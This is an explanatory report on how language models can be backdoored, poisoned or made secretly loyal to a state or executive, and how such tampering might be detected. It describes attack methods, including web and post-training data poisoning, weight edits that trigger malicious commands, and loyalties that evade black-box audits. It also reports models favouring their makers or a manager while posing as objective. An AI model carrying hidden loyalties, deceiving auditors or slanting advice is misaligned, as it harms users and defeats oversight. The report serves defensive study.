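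Graf and colleagues found the reverse trend after post-training. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one company over a rival. Before post-training, the effect was about as strong or stronger in the large models than in the small ones. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

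The two findings may be compatible. A general preference can come up in ordinary answers, so clean training may correct it. A backdoor stays inactive during clean training unless its trigger appears. Larger models probably do learn from fewer poisoned examples, but whether the learned behavior survives clean training likely depends on the kind of behavior.

Corrupted training data can also sabotage a model by making it worse at predicting text in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the measured harm from random corruption grew with model size and changed over the course of training. The paper didn't test backdoors.

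### From small models to frontier models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with each increase in size and showed no sign of levelling off. That is a long way to extrapolate from three models, the largest with 4 billion weights. Their post-training was also light. The reinforcement learning used only 200 practice tasks, each to be solved in one step, and there was no midtraining. However, the later steps of post-training did not weaken the natural-trigger backdoor in the largest model. The rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first step and 92.7% after the last.

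A real attacker would also have to get the poison into the data. In both main experiments the researchers added it themselves, after any filtering. Graf and colleagues used the published filters behind Dolma 3 to simulate what would happen to text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. About 5.5% of the affected pages passed the filters. After also accounting for the many pages that don't accept such text, they estimated that an outsider's text could reach the training data through 0.13% of crawled pages.

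That is more pages than all of Wikipedia contributes. But the added text was only a few dozen words per page, so its share of the tokens would be far below 0.13%. The estimate also covers one open set of filters, and frontier developers keep theirs private. A state could test the attack on its own models, but it would have to guess how another developer's data and training differ, and it might have to wait months for the new model's release to learn whether the attack had worked.

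An outsider would also get only one try per model. With the natural trigger, the rate of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model. For the largest model, it ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%, so luck may matter less as models grow.

Hu and colleagues' result is also limited by the behaviour they planted, which was one fixed command that contacts one fixed address. They did not show that poisoned web text can teach a model to write subtle security flaws suited to each customer's software, which is what a state would want from a backdoored coding model. A fixed address also makes the attack easier to counter, because once one victim finds it in a log, other organisations can block it and the developer can search the training data for it.

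A patient intelligence service might accept these odds, since publishing text is cheap and it would lose little if an attempt failed. But it couldn't count on the result, and it would have far more control with access to the developer's own systems.

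## What could an intruder, an insider or a supplier change?

An intruder or insider at an AI company could change almost anything that shapes its model, including the post-training data, the training code and the finished weights. A supplier can change only what it supplies, but every company that builds on the product receives the change. All three have more control over the result than someone who publishes poisoned text on the web and hopes a developer collects it.

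| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Control over the result | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training data | Write access to private data, or a contract to supply some of it | High, because little later training can undo it | Poisoned examples in the stored data |
| Training code | Permission to edit the code or run it on the cluster | High for sabotage, less clear for subversion | Readable changes in the code's history |
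| Finished weights | Write access to storage or servers | Complete for a swap, narrower for a small edit | A file that no longer matches earlier copies |
| A model that others build on | None at the victim company | High at release, less certain after the buyer's own training | A copy that the buyer can examine |

### What inside access adds

A poisoner on the web has to guess how a developer filters its data, but someone inside the company can read the filters, choose which stage of training to poison and look at the results. Banerjee and Aarne think post-training poisoning may succeed more often for this reason. Even an intruder who could only read files could learn from the filters what kinds of text get through.

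An attacker also needs far fewer poisoned examples in post-training. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained on small sets of demonstrations, some of them poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to make the agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. A customer-service agent with 7 billion weights, trained on 100 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones, leaked information in 97% of triggered tests (115 tasks, with three attempts at each). Forty poisoned examples had no effect, and 80 caused a leak in only 1% of tests. The backdoored agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents trained on clean data.

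In the web-poisoning experiment by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, roughly 500,000 poisoned documents got the largest agent to write the planted command in 51% of single attempts. Much of the gap is probably due to timing, because the web poison had to last through all of post-training, while the poison in the demonstrations came at the end.

Having far more than 4,000 post-training examples may not protect a frontier developer, because Souly and colleagues found that adding clean post-training data barely weakened the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples. But these experiments used small models, and a real developer might train the model through several more stages after the one the insider poisoned.

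The poisoned examples are also the main evidence against the attacker. They stay in the company's stored data, and simple methods leave the trigger in plain text, so an investigator who suspects a backdoor can search the data for it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that newer methods can hide poisoned examples even from a reviewer who knows how the attack works.

Outsiders can influence some post-training data. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could gradually shift a model by giving high ratings to answers it wants the model to produce more often.

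Companies sometimes let a strong model browse websites or use tools, then train a cheaper model on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues put malicious instructions into those websites and tools, which poisoned 2.3% to 5% of the training examples. After training on this data, the cheaper model followed the same instructions in 92% of web tests, up from 41%, and in every customer-service test, up from 17%.

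Access to the training code seems best suited to sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training infrastructure out of their report, but they consider it quite plausible that a state would plant bugs to slow a rival down, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. The intern whom ByteDance sued allegedly tampered with code too. Companies normally record code changes and who made them, so investigators have somewhere to start once somebody suspects sabotage.

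### Intruders and insiders compared

An intruder has to break in, find the right systems and avoid notice for long enough to use them. Each step can leave traces, such as unusual logins or malware. An employee logs in every day and already knows where monitoring is weak. An intelligence service can gain the same access and knowledge by recruiting an employee.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by states. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

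The law deters some insiders more than others. US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who tampers with a model using access the company granted.

### Replacing or editing the finished weights

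Among attacks on the finished weights, Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about an attacker swapping in a model trained elsewhere. A swap gives the attacker complete control and unlimited time to test the replacement beforehand. But the replacement has to perform like the original, or customers will notice. The attacker would therefore probably need to steal the original weights and modify them, so protection against theft also helps prevent swaps. After a swap, the company's training data and logs would look normal, but the weights file would no longer match a hash taken earlier.

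In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne gave a low priority to changing a few of the existing weights, although this sounds simpler. The edits they discussed were crude and easy to notice.

Five months later, Microsoft researchers reported a much less conspicuous edit in *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026). They changed six or seven of a model's neurons, the small computing units that the weights define. They chose neurons that contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers and altered them so that a trigger would make an agent write a command to download and run an attacker's program. The edit needed very little computing power compared with training a model.

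The researchers fitted one such edit to an Nvidia agent model with 8 billion weights, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the malicious command in 98.8% of triggered test sessions, with one prediction per session, and never did so in the ordinary sessions they checked. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights was harder to backdoor. The success rate was 51% after fitting on 23 examples and 83.7% after about 2,400. The edited Qwen model's scores on a maths test and a command-line test stayed close to the original's.

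The researchers measured these success rates by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so agents acting freely might behave differently. There has been at least one live demonstration, described in TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. The edited agent worked normally on a server for three turns, then encountered a particular error message and told the computer to download and run an outside script.

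Microsoft's result contradicts only part of what Banerjee and Aarne wrote. They relied on a drop in performance as the warning sign, but this edit causes almost none, so a developer who looked only at test scores would miss it. Their broader point that direct edits leave clear evidence still holds if the developer compares the weights with the originals, which TechRadar notes reveals even a tiny change. The change would also look suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) shifts weights broadly, while Zeng and colleagues changed a few by a lot.

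That comparison requires a clean original, so it fails if an insider edits the weights before the company saves its reference copy.

Without an original to compare against, a reviewer has to look for odd patterns in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector with the help of AI agents, and it caught 32 of 35 edited models while wrongly flagging 3 of 31 clean ones. It could help to check one suspicious model, but a repository that scanned 100,000 clean models at the same error rate would get nearly 10,000 false alarms. All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same basic method, so the detector may do worse against other edits.

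Like the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text, this edit produces only one fixed command, which makes it less useful to a state. An attacker who wanted subtler security flaws would probably still need to train the model.

The command also has to fit the format the surrounding software accepts. When the researchers tested an edited Qwen model with an agent format they hadn't used to fit the edit, it predicted the exact command only 40% of the time. An insider would know which format the company uses, while someone who uploads a tampered model for strangers to use would have to guess.

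The expertise needed for such an attack is becoming easier to get. Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026. According to TechRadar, a Microsoft researcher had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Getting write access to a frontier model's weights may now be harder than working out how to tamper with them.

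### Inheriting a supplier's backdoor

Many companies take somebody else's open-weight model and train it further. If that model has a backdoor, the further training might remove it.

Fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the backdoors in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. They made heavily backdoored agents by poisoning 25% or 50% of the training examples, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting buyer would. After thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked information in more than 90% of triggered customer-service tests and in all triggered web tests, with three attempts per customer-service task and two per web task. The clean web data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the poison removed, which should have given the buyer a good chance of overwriting the backdoor.

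Reinforcement learning didn't remove a backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent with a lower poisoning rate (5%) on 200 clean customer-service tasks. Its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, which is all a buyer would have seen, but the leak rate stayed at about 99.7%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the training never penalised the leak.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles almost as well as one trained from a clean starting point (91.55% against 91.68%), so the buyer would not have noticed the backdoor from its performance on that task.

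The strength of the original backdoor may explain some of the difference. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as one factor that may help a backdoor survive, and warns that a malicious supplier could make a backdoor more durable before releasing the model. A buyer with a large training budget might do better than the buyers in these experiments, which used small models and fairly little clean data. But clean training alone is a poor reason to trust a model of doubtful origin.

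Companies that buy data rather than models are also at risk. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post about coding agents, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on the user's computer.

### Whose model is it?

A company may not realise whose model it is building on. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the ancestry of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Of 46 models in one of their catalogues, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from Nvidia's own. The 8-billion-weight agent that Microsoft's researchers backdoored is one of the Qwen descendants.

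Nvidia discloses this ancestry in its documentation, but a customer who sees an American company's name may not look further. A supplier that leaves a parent model out of its documentation is more worrying. Chang and colleagues, at Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after a new developer has trained it further and renamed it.

They did this by listing each model's closest relatives in a large catalogue. When they compared the models' behaviour, Qwen models made up 28% of the relatives of the Qwen-based Nemotrons, against 15% of the whole catalogue. A separate comparison of weights gave 21% against 12%. So the ancestry is detectable, at least on average.

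These averages would not prove where a particular model came from. In the behavioural comparison, the share of Qwen relatives ranged from 0% to 54% for Nemotrons with Qwen ancestry, and from 1% to 38% for those built on Nvidia's own weights. Models can also resemble each other because their developers used similar data or trained them on answers from the same third model. A close match is therefore a reason to ask the supplier about the model's origin.

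Qwen ancestry also isn't evidence of a backdoor, which Chang and colleagues didn't look for. If something goes wrong, an investigator can use the ancestry to work out which earlier models to check. Chang and colleagues suggest a "bill of materials" for each model that lists its parents, its main datasets, any models that generated training data, and anyone who can still update it. Many companies would struggle to fill in even their own part. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that businesses rarely keep records of how they alter models after downloading them.

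### Malware in a model file

Ordinary malware can hide in a downloaded model because some older file formats hold code as well as weights. The security company Synacktiv describes malicious files on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. These files could give an attacker hidden access to the user's computer as soon as the model loaded.

Besides scanning for malware, defenders can store weights in safetensors, a newer format that contains no executable code. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that this does not address harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. A backdoored model can be saved as safetensors just like a clean one, because its weights are also only numbers.

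*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) goes further, arguing that a backdoor in the weights can't be distinguished from any other capability until the trigger appears. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the Microsoft detector found most of the edited models without knowing their triggers, but it may be true of backdoors learned through ordinary training.

An attacker could also hide a backdoor in the software that comes with some models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) demonstrated an attack contained entirely in that code. It stole sensitive strings from a company's private data during fine-tuning, without any earlier tampering with the weights.

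Malware in a model file attacks the computer that loads the file, usually straight away. A learned backdoor stays in the weights when someone copies them to another computer or converts them to a safer format, and it can remain inactive until one particular customer uses the model.

### Who is exposed to what?

For a closed frontier developer that trains its own models from scratch, the main danger is an intruder or insider who can reach the post-training data or the weights. Its models have no parent model to inherit a backdoor from, although they may learn from data that other companies' models generated. Customers can't check for themselves whether the weights have been swapped or edited, because they never see them.

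Suppliers can also give an intruder a way in. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported malware in two releases of a Microsoft library for building AI agents. The malware stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services. If an AI company installed such a library, the malware could steal the credentials that protect its training code or stored weights.

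Users of open-weight models face different risks. Anyone can download a model, edit it and upload the result under a plausible name, without breaking into the original developer's systems. Malware in model files is also mainly a risk to these users, though researchers at closed companies are exposed when they download open models.

The repository is also a weak point, because an intruder there could replace files that many people trust. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own security testing. The incident is evidence that attackers can get into the repository, but not that anyone has altered the models there.

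People who use an open-weight model unchanged can compare their copy with the developer's original. This catches tampering by a third party, but not a backdoor that the developer put there, perhaps under pressure from its government.

Customers of the coding tool Cursor have less protection than either group. A backdoor in Moonshot AI's weights could have carried over to the model that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built on them. Customers can download and examine Moonshot's original weights, but they can't inspect the version Anysphere runs for them.

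## Can a model be made secretly loyal to a state?

Researchers have made small language models secretly loyal to a politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Nobody has publicly shown a model that serves a state across many kinds of work, hides its loyalty and chooses effective methods on its own.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful person.

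This definition is broader than Banerjee and Aarne's because it includes loyalties that need a trigger. Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single trigger to any conversation. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed output to whatever would help the principal most. In the examples below, the imaginary country of Ruritania wants more tourists.

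| | When it activates | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backdoor | One trigger | One fixed action | When a request contains a certain rare word, the answer ends with "Visit Ruritania" |
| Narrow loyalty | One kind of situation | Its own choice, within one kind of action | When someone is planning a skiing holiday, the model argues for Ruritania in whatever way suits that person |
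| General loyalty | Any situation that offers an opportunity | Whatever helps the principal | The model also tilts an airline's choice of routes and a newspaper's travel rankings |

An attacker who plants a fixed backdoor has to decide in advance what the model will do. A model with a general loyalty to the state could respond to events the attacker never foresaw, which would be very useful to an intelligence service. But the model would have to work out what the state wants, recognise opportunities and judge the risk of exposure, so it could fail in many more ways.

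### A narrow loyalty in the laboratory

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, a narrow loyalty to an unnamed politician. The models were supposed to encourage harmful action if a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants.

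Each model showed the loyalty in at least one reply in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. No model showed it in more than 2.5% of similar conversations where the user wasn't extreme, or in more than 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using five black-box methods, which rely only on what a model writes. They asked each model directly about hidden loyalties, had it finish an answer they had started, had it continue raw text outside its assistant role, and had it write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts with each set of questions on each model. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, 20 times per model at each level of knowledge.

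| Level | What the auditor knows | Fixed questions: attempts that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model | Scores close to those of untampered models |
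| 5 | Both the situation and the principal | 18% in a check on the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Level 5 is hardly an audit, since the auditor already has the answer. Even then, the result is hard to interpret because small models sometimes go along with extreme requests. The smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its Petri conversations before anyone had tampered with it.

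At level 4 the fixed questions worked in about 5% of attempts on average. An auditor can ask hundreds of times, so that might be enough if a true confession stood out. But models under this kind of pressure also invent loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger had an AI judge flag suspicious answers, checked the 106 flagged answers by hand, and found that 35 were false alarms. They could identify the false alarms because they knew what they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

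Detection rates were also low partly because the loyalties were weak. The models behaved as intended in about 70% of scripted conversations, but all three did so less often in Petri's unscripted conversations, even at level 5. Petri found the behaviour in at most 3% of conversations with three other models, which were trained on a smaller share of poisoned data. A loyalty that rarely activates is hard for an auditor to find, but it is also less useful to the attacker.

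Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on how concerning they were as training material. They gave it no information about the principal or the activating situation. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the worst rating, and five of those were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five worst-rated conversations were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of the three was.

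These numbers are small, but the rater seems to have given the worst rating to about 2% of clean conversations. If only one conversation in a thousand were poisoned and the rater caught 40% of those, about one flagged conversation in fifty would be genuinely poisoned. A developer could tolerate that for a small post-training dataset. The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged harm, which makes them easier to flag than a subtle slant on foreign policy, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this kind of monitoring. It also doesn't help if an attacker swaps the finished weights.

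### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Kwon and colleagues point to Grok 4, a deployed frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions. Willison (July 2025), in *Grok*, described asking it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The reasoning that Grok displayed included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

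Grok's standing instructions, which it repeated on request, told it to look for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model knew xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

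This is a useful analogy for a secret loyalty, but it is not evidence of tampering, and there is no sign that anyone trained the model to defer to Musk. The search was not well hidden, since anyone who opened the displayed reasoning could see it. Kwon and colleagues say that the model consulted Musk's views "systematically", which seems too strong because the behaviour was erratic. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, it wrote a long comparison instead.

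xAI had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, but Willison had reached the same one independently before the company commented. A later episode is harder to read. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* describes Grok praising Musk so extravagantly that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk said users had manipulated the model, although Engadget thought many of the questions looked straightforward.

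Milder favouritism of this sort is fairly common. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own maker than towards the other companies. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. The paper found no such effect in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

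Finke and Casper's data can't show whether the cause is a deliberate choice by the company, a side effect of something like training on employees' writing, or a goal the model developed by itself. The bias also seems to depend on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models became more optimistic about a forecast when a post about it tagged the company that made them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly less optimistic.

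A model can come to favour someone by accident, which makes deliberate loyalty harder to prove. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay comparing planted loyalties with goals that arise by accident, argues that the more prominent a person or group is in the training data, the weaker a model's loyalty to them is as evidence that someone planted it. If a model favoured its own company's founder, that would prove very little, but it would be much harder to explain as an accident if an American model quietly favoured a foreign intelligence service.

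### Executives as rival principals

Banerjee worries most about models being made secretly loyal to states or to the leaders of AI companies. These leaders already have the access and the power to override security rules, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. Banerjee also expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself.

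An executive may have more to lose than a state if caught. In Banerjee and Aarne's comparison of attackers, an insider faces criminal prosecution, while a state faces diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. But an executive can have a motive out of self-interest, without being recruited by a foreign state. So it would be a mistake for a company to guard only against foreign spies and leave its own leadership in sole charge of the checks.

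### What a catastrophe would require

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm, up to and including a coup, only if three conditions hold at the same time.

- **Loyalty.** The model has to understand the principal's goal, and training has to instil that goal and not some distorted version of it.
- **Concealment.** The model has to hide the loyalty from its developer and anyone else who oversees it.
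- **Capability and access.** The model has to be clever enough, and in the right position, to make a real difference for the principal.

Banerjee considers the loyalty condition met or nearly met, partly because the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiment didn't affect other behaviour. That is good evidence that training can keep a narrow loyalty from broadening, but much weaker evidence that a broad loyalty would have the intended target. A model trained to favour North Korea's leader might learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would soon reveal the tampering.

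Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of the three. Developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels, which no one can do to a human spy. These advantages shrink as models become more capable.

For capability, Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots and other physical systems. Automated research is likely to come first. A loyal model that trains its successors could pass the loyalty on without further help from the attacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sets a similar threshold, which is AI matching expert humans in AI research. AI companies are working hard to reach that level, so this condition offers little reassurance.

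### Is defence easier than against accidental misalignment?

A misaligned model has goals its developer didn't intend. Training can produce such goals without any attacker. Banerjee gives five reasons to think secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, though not easy.

A developer could plant secret loyalties in test models, learn what marks they leave and look for the same marks in other models. Banerjee presents this only as a possibility, and attackers can run tests too. The essay on schemer motivations points out that an attacker who knows which audits a developer uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Keeping some audits secret would help against outsiders, but less against an employee who works on them.

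Banerjee also expects attackers to need a company's own AI systems to do the technical research. A human would have to instruct them in plain language, so the company could monitor its staff's chat logs instead of trying to follow everything its AI systems do. This is sensible, but a state could do the work on its own computers, with its own models, and bring only the finished data or weights into the company, leaving no incriminating chat to find. The executives whom Banerjee fears most are also the people best placed to get around the monitoring.

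Another reason is that catching an attacker can end the threat. A company that discovers a disloyal researcher can fire that person and retrain the model, whereas retraining a misaligned model may produce the same problem again. Removing the attacker works well against individuals but, as Banerjee concedes, much less well against states, because an intelligence service that loses one insider can recruit another. The developer also has to identify the culprit correctly. A model's loyalty to one country does not prove that the country planted it, since a rival might have done so to discredit that country.

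The fear of being caught may still deter some attackers, though it cannot prevent an accident of training. The other two reasons matter more for defence because they offer ways to find a secret loyalty.

### How short is the list of principals?

An attacker will want the model to serve someone in particular, whereas a goal the model acquires by accident could be almost anything. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, the people a model might be made to serve, who are mainly senior officials in various governments and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical employee with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

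The list is short, but an auditor who knows the right name may still not find the loyalty. At level 4, Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew the principal and still found little. When Lamerton and Roger substituted other politicians in the Petri audits of the 7-billion-weight model, the true principal stood out only if the auditor also knew the activating situation. When the auditor had both the name and the situation, the fixed questions revealed the loyalty in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

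An auditor therefore has to search combinations of principals and situations. Suppose there are 100 plausible situations and each combination takes 20 conversations. Testing 25 principals would then take 50,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 would take four million. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, but 50,000 automated conversations before a major release seem affordable for a frontier developer. The bigger worry is that the 100 situations might not include one in which the model acts on its loyalty.

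A state can also act through a ministry, a ruling party, a state-owned company or a front organisation, so one country may need several entries. Choosing an obscure principal could make the attack easier to detect, though. A model will already have learned roughly what the Chinese Communist Party wants, but the attacker would have to teach it the aims of an unknown front group, probably with extra training data that the developer could find.

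Comparing how a model treats different principals seems more promising than asking it about hidden loyalties. At a weekend hackathon in July 2026, a participant gave a 7-billion-weight test model identical business and legal scenarios, changing only the name of the company. According to *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, the model denied any hidden loyalty when asked, but it was clearly softer on one company than on the other. This result comes from only one small model. Finke and Casper used the same approach on commercial models and needed a large statistical test to detect a bias that no ordinary user would notice.

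### Can rival models check each other?

Banerjee argues that one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading AI company, so their models shouldn't all have the same secret loyalty. If a government suspected a model of secret loyalty, it could give the same task to models from several developers and investigate where they disagreed. Accidental misalignment might affect every company's models in the same way, and the comparison would then miss it because they would all give the same wrong answer.

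Finke and Casper's results support this up to a point. The companies' models had different biases, so comparing them exposed the favouritism. Finke and Casper also used AI models as graders and found no sign that the graders favoured their own makers. But the graders weren't told which company's model had written each answer, so they had little opportunity to do so.

Other biases are common to all the models. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in the role of an assistant reporting to a manager. The models tilted their recommendations towards the manager's personal interests without being told to, and often presented the result as objective business advice. Checking one model's advice against another company's model wouldn't have exposed this bias.

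Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Cursor's flagship model and many of Nvidia's are derived from Chinese models, and developers train their models on the outputs of each other's. A secret loyalty in a parent model could carry over to several products with different names.

If two models give different answers, that doesn't by itself show that either is secretly loyal to a state, because models that haven't been tampered with often disagree too. Cross-checking is probably most useful for code, where a second model can look for a particular flaw and a person can confirm it. For political or strategic advice, there may be no agreed right answer to check against. A loyalty that activates only in one ministry's work will be missed unless the comparison includes that work.

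Banerjee adds that the method fails if one company pulls far ahead, because there would be no equal to check its model, and thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

### The case for doubt

The experiments so far are far from producing a model that could serve a state as a general agent. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion weights and was loyal to one politician in one kind of conversation. It didn't have to plan, wait for a good moment or weigh the risk of exposure. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from the research training programme MATS, still lists the range of situations that could activate a loyalty, and the range of actions it could lead to, as something to explore.

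Even the narrow version was much harder to instil than a backdoor. In the same model, a fixed backdoor reached a 100% attack success rate in 200 tests after fewer than 900 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. If broader loyalties keep requiring more poisoned data, a general loyalty might need so much that someone would notice.

It might not keep rising. Frontier models have learned far more about governments and their aims than these Qwen models have, so an attacker may only need to train them to act on that knowledge. Nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

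The attacker also has to get a model to pursue exactly the intended goal in situations nobody tested, a problem AI developers haven't solved. Developers can experiment openly and correct mistakes after release, but a foreign service would have to get it right in secret, and the loyalty would have to survive the updates that companies keep making to models already in use. If it went wrong, the state might end up relying on a model that was loyal to nobody. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that some attackers would accept a high risk of this for a small chance of controlling a superintelligence.

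Most spying doesn't require a secretly loyal model. A state that wants access to one organisation's network would do better with a fixed backdoor, which is easier to plant and test.

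## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

Researchers can find some backdoors in a finished model, mostly simple ones in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. They do much worse when the trigger is a theme or a situation, or when the backdoor works only some of the time. Further training can weaken a backdoor, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm it is gone.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

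An ordinary test gives the model a set of requests and checks the answers. Someone testing for a backdoor doesn't know which request would trigger it and can't try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on detection, notes that the vocabulary of a modern language model often exceeds 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10²² sequences of five tokens. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about a million years.

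The tester usually doesn't know what the hidden behaviour looks like either, and could take a planted security flaw for an ordinary mistake.

Researchers try to detect backdoors by looking for side effects in the model's weights, its responses to unusual inputs, or its internal activity. Nearly all of these methods need access to the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

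The US intelligence community's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, ran the largest public test of these methods. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The early rounds used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Later rounds added text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and eventually language models with up to 9 billion weights.

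In each detection round, research teams received labelled models and built a detector. They submitted it as sealed software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. The teams couldn't examine the hidden models by hand. Over time the evaluators released fewer labelled models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored.

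The programme's main score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares the best results from methods that work backwards to a trigger with those of one method that analyses weights. A dash means the report's main results for that method don't include that round.

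| Type of model and date of round | Hidden test models | Working backwards to a trigger | Analysing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (sentiment), March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
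| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

### Statistical analysis of weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which can leave a statistical trace. One type of detector looks for this trace by reducing each model to a list of measurements, such as the largest weight in each layer and how widely the weights vary. It then learns from labelled examples which measurements separate backdoored models from clean ones. This is quick because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

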